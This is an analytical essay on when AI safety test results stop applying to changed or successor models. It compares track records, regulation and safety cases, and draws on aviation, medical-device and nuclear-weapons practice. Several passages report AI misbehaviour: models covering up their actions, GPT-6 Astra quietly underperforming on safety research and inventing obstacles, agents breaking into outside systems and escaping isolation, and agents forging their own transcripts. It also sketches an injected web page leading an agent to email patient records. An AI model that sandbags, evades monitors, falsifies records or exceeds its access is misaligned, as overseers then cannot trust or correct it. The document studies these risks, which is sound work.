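Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also draws on experience with earlier models. It considers whether the company's current models might have a severe, undetected misalignment that is pervasive rather than limited to certain contexts. The report rates this as very unlikely and gives four supporting claims. One is that experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely", the same word the report uses for its direct assessment of the new models' alignment. Two other claims, about how Anthropic trained these models and about experiments with deliberately bad training, get only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic therefore seems to rely heavily on its record with older models.

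If a flaw affected nearly everything a model did, at least some users would probably notice it after months of use, and Anthropic's earlier models were very widely used. If similar training never produced such a flaw in those models, that is a reason to expect none in the next one.

A record of finding no misalignment depends on how well people looked. If Anthropic's methods had missed some kind of misalignment in Opus 4, it would have counted Opus 4 as a good predecessor, and the same methods could miss the problem again in Mythos 5. The record is also short. Under the rule Littlewood and Strigini applied to a developer's past products, 20 good models in a row would still leave about a 1 in 22 chance that the next one is bad. Even that figure assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones as much as they resemble one another, which is the point in dispute.

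By August the record also included misaligned behaviour. In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively covered up what they were doing. Then Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in UK AISI's hacking exercise. These problems were unknown until somebody noticed them, which weakens the defence that Anthropic's claim is only about unknown problems. The August report raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", in which case experience with earlier models would be a poor guide to later ones.

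### A reason that weakens as models improve

METR reviewed this part of the August report too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk from its models as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the quality of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication, though it made no redactions.

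A simple formula shows why this reason is a poor basis for claims about successors. Suppose that

risk = m × k × (1 − s)

where m is the chance that a model has dangerous goals, k is the chance that a model with such goals could carry out a catastrophic plan if nobody stopped it, and s is the chance that safeguards would stop it. Take some invented numbers. If the evidence can't push m below 10%, safeguards would work half the time and k is 1%, the risk is 0.05%. If the next model has the same goals and the same safeguards but k rises to 20%, the risk is 1%, or 20 times as high.

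The other two numbers would probably get worse as well. A more capable model is more likely to get past a monitor, which lowers s. It is also more likely to recognise and pass an alignment test whatever its goals are, so the same clean result is weaker evidence about m. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that models in the relatively near future might be able to subvert many of its assessments and safeguards on purpose.

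Limited capability is a good reason to think a particular model is safe, so METR's judgement about the July models may still be right. But the same reason can't support a claim about a successor designed to be more capable.

### Worse work on safety research

Conduct can change from one model to the next. OpenAI reported such a case in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave models matched coding tasks, describing the work either as safety research or as research to improve capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research, and it didn't say that it was holding back. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

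This is a strong counterexample because the test clearly could detect the behaviour, so an insensitive test doesn't explain Sol's result. As far as anyone can tell, the problem was absent in Sol and appeared only in its successor. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work and that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but it couldn't find the exact cause. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The company adds that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. That makes Astra's motives look less sinister, but it doesn't help a researcher who thinks the work has been done properly.

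Astra received fewer flags than Sol in OpenAI's simulated coding work, so it was not simply a worse-behaved model. Changes between other models have gone both ways too. Mythos 5 behaved much worse in the rebuilt hacking exercise than the models before and after it, and Fable 5.2 reacted far more to the announcement of a test than Fable 5.1 had. A developer who knows how the last model behaved on one measure can't even assume that the next one will move in the same direction on another.

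Anthropic's pilot report had listed a very similar test a year earlier, among experiments that would strengthen its case. Researchers would give a model the same tasks but tell it either that the work would help limit its own behaviour or that it served some other goal. The company had tried this on a small scale with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but hadn't built a version sensitive enough to find subtle sandbagging.

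### What a bounded claim would need

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development. Her other complaint, that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, is easier to address.

Heron's developer could begin by specifying which successors it means and what it expects of them. For example, it could claim that any Heron model trained by the same method, with up to three times as much computation, will complete on average no more than 15 of the 20 steps in the network attack. This claim covers a defined range of models, uses a measure that isn't stuck at zero, and includes a number that could turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's scope table partly did this by stating limits such as the fivefold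 increase in computation. In its 2025 review, METR recommended that the company also make more predictions in advance about its models' performance.

The developer should then check how well its method would have predicted past models. If it has nine earlier forecasts, and the next one is no different in kind, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the next error will be larger than any of the nine. More generally, with n past forecasts the chance is

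1 / (n + 1)

If a developer has forecast results for only four comparable models, and the next model is no different in kind, there is a 1 in 5 chance that its next forecast will miss by more than any before. That the next model is no different in kind is a large assumption. Someone forecasting OpenAI's loss could have had a good record from 2022 to 2025 and still have missed what happened in 2026. A developer that plans to use a new training method or much more reinforcement learning should treat the model as outside the range of its past forecasts, however accurate they were.

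A claim about conduct is harder to bound, because no known scaling law predicts honesty. The developer would need to explain why Heron left the confidential files alone and show that Heron 2 will also receive the training responsible for this. It could also test saved checkpoints during training. OpenAI's finding suggests that this might be worthwhile, since the gap in Astra's work grew during reinforcement learning and a developer measuring it at intervals could have seen it grow.

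Once Heron 2 exists, its developer can test it directly and has much less need to argue from Heron's results. That argument matters most earlier, when the developer is deciding whether to start the training run, how securely to run it, and whether its staff can use early versions that nobody has yet fully tested.

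## How do developers and regulators decide when a pass has expired?

Heron's developer will keep changing the model after its first tests, so the developer needs a rule for when the old results stop counting. By late 2026, the largest AI companies, the European Union and California all had such rules. The rules differ mainly in what triggers a new assessment: the passage of time, more computing power, a rise in measured capability, a lack of similarity to an older model, or an incident.

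### Why not retest every time?

Thorough testing is slow. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of severe risks. If Heron's developer finishes an update every two weeks, it will have finished two more by the time it has tested the first.

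Delaying an update to retest the system can also be dangerous. When attackers find a wording that defeats a safeguard, the developer may need to retrain a classifier within days, and attackers could keep using that wording during a month of tests. Many other updates are so minor that a full retest would probably find nothing.

Testing too often can make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required new evaluations every three months. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says it once finished three days late and that the extra time improved the results. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic has an interest in a looser deadline, but its explanation is plausible because drawing out a model's best performance takes time.

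On this reasoning, the Code lets companies reuse any part of a model's earlier assessment that is still appropriate. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the developer shows that the largest is safe, and it applies similar protections to the other two, it has little left to do for them. This works well for dangerous abilities, which smaller models usually have less of, but less well for conduct, which doesn't reliably improve or worsen with size.

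### Elapsed time

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of with each new model. Each report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, so it may be about seven months out of date by the time the next one appears. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every three and a half months, it will quadruple in that time.

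To fill the gap, Anthropic has a second rule that it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For an unreleased model, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Staff may therefore use such a model for a month before outsiders read about the risks, or longer if the company is slow to reach that judgement.

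The EU Code requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A company can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the current model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to) have not changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Code, loosens the second exception by requiring only that the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". That exception would cover a model that had become more deceptive but no more capable. OpenAI would still have to update the report if it had reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer held, but that would depend on somebody noticing the deception.

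Any schedule will miss a change that does its damage between two dates. Grok's old instructions were live for only 16 hours.

### Computing power

Anthropic's original policy tried to set in advance when a pass would expire. The company would leave a safety buffer large enough for a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method, and would test again after a fourfold increase. If the buffer was as large as intended, a pass would remain valid until the next test.

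Anthropic later admitted that its evaluations in one field were not designed to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't predict one with confidence using its techniques. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold figure but kept the fourfold trigger, alongside a requirement to retest after six months of accumulated improvements from later training and tools. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and replaced both with the schedule of risk reports.

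The EU uses the amount of computation spent on modifying a model to decide who is responsible for the modified version. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations. The new provider's duties cover only its modification.

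The threshold does not apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the developer does to its model after the main training run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer remains responsible for assessing it.

Because the threshold is high, the hospital that fine-tuned Heron doesn't have to run tests for biological weapons, which seems right. But most fine-tuning stays far below the threshold, including the kind that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and rewriting a model's instructions uses no training computation. A compute threshold will therefore miss almost any harmful change that takes little computation to make.

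### Measured capability

Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay more attention to what the changed model can do. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company normally fully assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first releasing it. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has either meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if the company believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risks.

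To check the first condition, Google DeepMind looks at the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores after each round of later training. It may also run shortened versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level so that a model should set off an alert before reaching that level between full assessments. If a model sets off an alert but the company judges it still far from dangerous, the company may move the threshold.

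OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release and some agents it uses only internally. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights. It covers smaller updates if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. OpenAI can't know whether an update has done so without measuring it, so it needs a small test to decide whether to run a large one. If the small test leaves out the ability that improved, OpenAI may never run the large one.

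A trigger based on evaluation results can work quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could no longer rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, after evaluations over the previous few days. A timetable or a compute threshold might have taken months to prompt the same finding.

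But a capability trigger can miss a change in conduct, such as the drop in refusals in some of Kadadekar's compressed models. Under OpenAI's framework, compressed or fine-tuned copies of a model below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This default is sensible for the severe harms the framework covers, since a model that can't help with an attack does little damage if it agrees to try, but it doesn't help a hospital worried about ordinary bad advice.

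California leaves much of the decision to the companies. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires the largest developers to publish how they decide what counts as one, and then to follow that method. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* observes that company policies have served as a foundation for laws such as SB 53. Under SB 53, the wording of a company's policy can also determine its legal duties.

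### Declared similarity

Companies can also avoid a full assessment under the EU Code by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, called the safe reference model. They must meet three conditions for each risk:

1. They do not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
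3. They know of no difference between the models, including in propensities and safeguards, that they could expect to increase the risk materially.

A company whose model qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators or six-monthly updates. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

The third condition covers only known differences, so a developer that never measured refusals could in good faith declare a compressed copy of Heron similarly safe, even if refusals had fallen by half.

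### Incidents and better tests

Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss can also make an assessment out of date, even if it involved only a similar model. This is useful because other developers may have the same problem, as Anthropic found when it searched its own records after the Hugging Face break-in.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents to the EU's AI Office. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for the most advanced models on 2 August 2026.

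A rule that requires a new assessment after an incident works only once something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's poor work on safety research, so such a rule would not have prompted a new assessment until staff became suspicious.

A pass can expire even if the model and its users stay the same. Under the Code, companies must update a report if new developments materially undermine the validity of the old tests, or if evaluation methods materially improve. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it. A better scaffold for Heron may therefore invalidate a test that was good when the developer ran it.

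### A chain of equivalent hips

American regulators have relied on declared similarity for medical devices since 1976. A manufacturer can sell many kinds of device without a clinical trial if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The older device, called the predicate, may have reached the market the same way. The first predicates were on sale before the 1976 law, and the FDA had never reviewed them for safety.

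*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one such chain for the ASR XL, an artificial hip from DePuy in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. DePuy did not have to show in a clinical trial that the hip was safe. The hip's ancestry went back more than five decades through dozens of devices, including metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one. Records from England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years.

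Each comparison in the chain may have looked reasonable, but small differences can add up, as they can with repeated fine-tuning. Errors of judgement add up too. If each finding of equivalence has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that ten findings are all right is only about 60%.

The companies' rules partly avoid the problem of small improvements adding up unnoticed. Google DeepMind compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than with its immediate predecessor. Anthropic compares a new release with all the models whose risks it has publicly analysed. A series of small improvements should therefore eventually count as a large one.

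The EU Code generally requires a safe reference model to have gone through the full assessment itself, which should also keep chains of comparison short. It makes an exception for models that were on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. A company can use one of these as a reference if it knows enough about the model and has no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. Like the hip implants from before 1976, such a model may never have passed the assessment that later models can partly skip by being compared with it. The exception probably matters less each year, since a new frontier model is likely to outscore anything from early 2025.

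### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers face a similar choice between testing a changed design from scratch and relying on earlier approvals. Under US rules, a manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft must generally meet the latest safety requirements. It may meet older ones instead if the change is not significant, if the parts in question are unaffected, or if meeting the latest ones would be impractical or add little to safety. Boeing used this process for the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017 as an amended version of a design from 1967.

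The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the early design, MCAS moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and let a reading from a single sensor activate it. Key FAA staff did not know how much the system had changed. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

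MCAS was new software, so the rule for changed aircraft did not exempt it from review. The more serious mistake was to keep relying on earlier judgements about the hazard after the system had become about four times as powerful. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise a malfunction and respond correctly. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded that the process for changed aircraft handled separate changes well but did not adequately address their combined effects or how crews would respond. The panel recommended evaluating every change in the context of the whole aircraft.

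The same advice applies to Heron. A hospital might add a browser, then memory, then permission to send emails, and find each harmless when tested alone. A model with all three could read a malicious web page, remember its instructions and email patients' records to a stranger.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has since adopted a method that suits software better, the "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell a device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans in 2022. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but needs a new one for most significant changes outside the plan.

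The maker of a sepsis model, for example, might plan to retrain it every three months on data from new patients, without changing its inputs or purpose. The maker could promise to release a new version only if its AUC on patients not used in training was at least 0.80 overall and did not fall at any hospital. The FDA would review this rule once instead of every update.

Congress also blocked one way that a chain like the hip implant's could form. A manufacturer that claims its device is equivalent to one with a change plan must compare it with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, not with a version changed under the plan.

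Such a plan depends on its tests, which become less reliable with reuse. Suppose a bad update has a 5% chance of passing. If a company tests 20 bad updates and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The company should therefore record failed attempts and regularly collect test data from new patients.

Plans are also harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a sepsis score, which has one purpose and an outcome that doctors can check. Heron's developer could base a plan on its claim about a range of customers' versions. But it would struggle to list every new use customers might find for the updated model, or to name a measurement that would detect every change in the model's behavior.

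## What other evidence can support a claim that tests cannot?

People trust some technologies, such as airliners and American nuclear weapons, more than any test could justify. In both of these well-studied cases, the trust rests largely on other kinds of evidence.

### Airliners and their ancestors

Regulators require an airliner's critical systems to average a billion hours between failures. No test could run long enough to confirm this, yet airliners have turned out to be about that reliable. John Downer, the sociologist who studied the bird-strike tests, examines this puzzle in *Rational Accidents* (2023).

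Officially, the FAA works out a new aircraft's reliability from tests and calculations. Downer argues that in practice it looks at how earlier aircraft have performed, satisfies itself that the changes won't make the new one less reliable, and assumes that it will do about as well. This usually works because manufacturers change so little. Electronic flight controls and composite materials were both expected to save a lot of fuel, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until air forces had used them for decades.

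The industry also learns from its failures. After the loss of two De Havilland Comets in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that the corners of the rectangular windows caused stress fractures, which pressure tests had missed. Airliners now have oval windows. Such a specific lesson is useful only while the design stays roughly the same.

Concorde is an example of an airliner without a stable design. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, while the Boeing 737 made about 232 million. Concorde had no serious accident until one crashed near Paris in July 2000. But by the rule of three, even 50,000 flights without a crash would have shown only that its crash rate was below about one in 17,000 flights. With the crash included, Downer puts its reliability at about a tenth that of conventional airliners.

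AI models build up a track record much faster than Concorde did. If a failure happens once in a million uses and users notice it, a few weeks of heavy use will reveal more than most test sets. Heavy use is less helpful for ruling out disasters. Suppose Heron works for four months without causing a disaster, and then its developer replaces it. The developer can be 95% confident only that Heron would cause, on average, no more than one disaster every 40 days. That limit is the same whether Heron handled a thousand jobs a day or a billion, because more jobs also mean more chances for a disaster.

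To use the airliner method, a developer would have to keep a model nearly unchanged for years. In 1994, the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* reported that an airliner took four to five years from go-ahead to certification, but AI companies replace their best models within months. A developer could freeze one version for hospitals and power companies and offer its newer models to other customers. The frozen version would build up a track record, but it would fall behind newer models in ability while attackers' tools kept improving.

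Successive AI models share much of their architecture and training, so developers might argue that they too are variations on one design. That similarity helps a little with forecasts of general ability, but less with forecasts of conduct, which can change with the details of fine-tuning. Even in aviation, regulators could never perfectly define a "light modification", as Downer points out in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*.

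A more serious objection is that aviation learned partly from crashes. Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, reports 51 fatal commercial accidents in 1929, roughly one for every million miles flown. Nobody would accept learning this way from AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to learn from near misses and smaller failures instead, and hope that these have the same causes as the large ones.

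### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States exploded more than a thousand nuclear devices before it stopped testing in September 1992. Its weapons have been ageing since, and the government still has to decide each year whether they would work.

In a 2012 article, the sociologists Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke describe how the weapons laboratories repaired the credibility of their knowledge after losing their most convincing test, the nuclear explosion. The laboratories turned to computer simulation, tests of components and the judgement of experienced designers. Every year they take some weapons apart and look for cracks, corrosion and failing electronics. In underground experiments, they compress plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They check their simulations against these results and against records from the old nuclear tests.

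The laboratories summarise part of this evidence by comparing margins with uncertainties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first stage of a weapon must release at least 5 units of energy to set off the second. If the simulation predicts 8 units, the margin M is 3. If the prediction could be wrong by 1.5 units, the uncertainty U is 1.5, and

M / U = 2

A ratio well above 1 is reassuring. Ageing can lower it by reducing the margin or by making the prediction less certain.

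To copy this method, an AI developer would need a physical or statistical model of how the system fails, a known point at which it fails, and records of full-scale events for checking the simulation. AI developers currently have none of these for catastrophic misbehaviour. Developers can observe what Heron does in a simulated power grid, but they have no archive of real AI attacks on power grids to check whether the simulation leaves out something important.

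Changing designs would be a problem here too. While refurbishing one type of warhead in the 2000s, engineers had to make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for the first time in years. The new batches didn't perform like the old ones because modern purification was removing an impurity that the material needed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered. A developer that repeats what it believes is the same training recipe for Heron 2 could likewise leave out something that had kept Heron honest.

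The comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because Heron's developer can run the complete model millions of times, whereas the weapons laboratories can't explode a single weapon. But Heron, unlike a warhead, may be able to recognise a test.

It is also unclear how much the laboratories' success proves. Sims, who worked at Los Alamos, and Henke explain how people came to believe the experts again, but they don't establish whether the weapons would work. The laboratories also have an interest in the expensive programme that replaced testing. The laboratories' best defence is that inspections could have produced evidence against the weapons, and sometimes did, by finding defects that needed repair.

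### A safety case for Heron

Neither example rests on a single decisive result, so someone has to show how the pieces of evidence fit together. Engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide one into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Here is a fragment for the hospital that uses Heron:

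| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | As the hospital now runs it, Heron opens confidential files it doesn't need in fewer than 1 in 300 jobs |
| Evidence | It opened none in 1,000 simulated jobs, modelled on a random sample of last month's work |
| Assumption | Heron behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Defeating condition | Logs from real work show that it opens such files more often than the claim allows |
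| Reopening event | Anyone changes Heron's weights, instructions or tools |

The argument is that 1,000 clean jobs support a bound of about 0.3%, and that the bound applies to real work because the jobs resemble it and Heron isn't behaving differently because it is being tested. Writing this down makes it obvious that the 1,000 jobs are no evidence for the assumption. If the defeating condition occurs, the claim is wrong, whereas after a reopening event the claim may still be true but the hospital no longer has good grounds for it.

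The hospital may not know that a reopening event has happened. Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations build on models owned by others, who can update them without notice. The hospital would therefore need its supplier to promise to warn it before every change.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish claims that rest on outside controls, such as having no internet connection, from claims that rest on the model itself, such as its tendency to refuse. A claim about an outside control seems more likely to remain true when the model changes, because unplugging a cable cuts the connection whatever the model's weights are. Software controls are less dependable. OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, so a claim about containment may also need to be checked again for a more capable successor.

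### Safe because its predecessor was

One argument that Lee and colleagues catalogue is that System X is safe because it "is similar to System Y, which is safe". A related claim is that a new version is at least as safe as the one already in use. Both are attractive when nobody can say how safe a system needs to be, and Downer thinks regulators judge airliners in a similar way.

In AI, the second half of the premise is often missing. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that they often compared systems with a baseline without reporting what assurance the baseline had. Heron's predecessor may have only passed the same 1,000 jobs, whereas an airliner's predecessor has flown for decades.

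Matching results can also hide a large difference. Suppose Heron opens unneeded files in 1 job in 100,000, and Heron 2 does so in 1 in 1,000, a rate 100 times higher. If each does 1,000 jobs, there is a 36% chance that neither will open an unneeded file. Small declines can also add up, as they did in the chain of hip implants. Ten updates that each raise Heron's failure rate by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6. The safety case should therefore name one fixed version for comparison and state how much worse than that version a successor may be.

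A safety case can be worse than useless if the people writing it already assume the system is safe. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years. Later modifications, including equipment for refuelling in the air, had made that record a poor guide. The defeating condition is therefore probably the most valuable row in Heron's table, because to fill it in, the writers must say what would change their minds.

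### Staged release and field data

A developer can release a model to a small share of its customers first. This provides evidence about the premise that test jobs resemble real ones, because the jobs now are real ones. If the early customers bring n jobs, a failure happens in a share p of them, and people notice a share d of the failures, then the chance of noticing at least one is about

1 − e^(−n × p × d)

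Suppose Heron 2 leaks a patient's record once in 100,000 jobs, and early customers give it 300,000 jobs. If people notice every leak, the chance of catching the problem is 95%. If they notice one leak in ten, the chance is 26%. OpenAI's trial of its flattering GPT-4o update had plenty of users, but the chance that a given instance of flattery would be noticed as a problem was close to zero because many of them liked it.

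The early customers should also be chosen at random. Volunteers may be more careful than most people, and attackers may wait until the model is more widely available. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't stage the release this way, because anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

Field data can show how people use a product even when nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team studies how people interact with Claude at scale, and nearly 81,000 users took part in one of its interview studies. The company has also released a dataset for outside researchers. Such data can help testers write more realistic tasks. However, users can report only what they noticed, and the company decides what goes into the dataset.

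Few safety cases use evidence from after release. At most a tenth of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed linked their claims to operational monitoring and to decisions about what to do next.

### Incident reports

A single incident can overturn an assumption that months of uneventful use seemed to support. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's break-ins during hacking exercises to poor operational security and to two problems with the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in its reports on earlier models. The incidents added evidence that these known flaws could hurt people outside the company, which a test score can't settle by itself.

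Near misses are useful for the same reason and happen more often. In October 2026 Anthropic published further examples of unintended actions that its models took in evaluations and internal use, according to its *Alignment* page. Other developers can use such examples to decide what to test for, but they can't estimate a failure rate from them unless the company also reports how many runs it searched and how likely it was to notice a problem.

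A National Academies report on aircraft certification observed that most systems for collecting incident data were not set up to find hazards caused by unusual combinations of factors, each of which may look minor alone. A hospital that filed separate reports about Heron's browser, memory and email could easily miss the danger of Heron having all three.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outsiders can check whether a developer's account of its evidence is accurate and complete, but only as far as their access allows. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) reports in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they had about 1,300 transcripts and a message board that the agents had used. METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't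 either.

Transcripts are good evidence for the first kind of claim, about what happened. They are much weaker evidence about why it happened, or whether it would happen again with different instructions, because finding out requires running the model again. In this case even the transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents had looked for ways to edit them, and METR found successful small-scale forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It couldn't rule out better forgeries that it had missed.

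A safety case should therefore state what access the reviewers had. METR's agreement is stronger evidence if METR could rerun the model, inspect its training and interview staff freely than if it read a selection of documents. METR agreed with some of the conclusions in Anthropic's risk reports, for example, without being able to verify all of the evidence. Wide access can expose trade secrets and users' private data, and reviewers who depend on the company for access may hesitate to annoy it. But without access, outside reviewers mostly repeat the developer's own judgement.

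### Looking inside the model

All the evidence so far concerns what a model does. Interpretability researchers try to work out from a network's internal activity how it produces its behaviour. Behavioural tests can't support one of the assumptions in Heron's table, but this kind of evidence could. Volkswagen's cars passed every laboratory test, but anyone who had read and understood their software could have found the part that recognised the test.

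Nobody can yet read a large model that way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems on which it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team there had aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

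This is partly because older kinds of evidence are getting weaker. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A reviewer can learn less from a transcript when the model does more of its reasoning internally.

More limited tools can still test particular premises. The speaker in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, names Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the case studies that influenced him most. One way to check the assumption in Heron's table is to weaken a model's internal signs of test awareness, as researchers have done with open models. Anthropic also investigates incidents and monitors its models with tools that translate internal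 activity into text.

Interpretability tools need positive controls too, such as models that researchers have trained to deceive. Even if the tools detect deception in those models, deception in Heron might look different inside the network. Interpretability is attractive mainly because it may fail for different reasons than behavioural tests do, though the same features of a model could cause both to fail.

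Anthropic's team doesn't consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Heron's developer could reasonably delay a release because such a tool found something worrying, but it shouldn't release a model it would otherwise hold back just because the tool found nothing.
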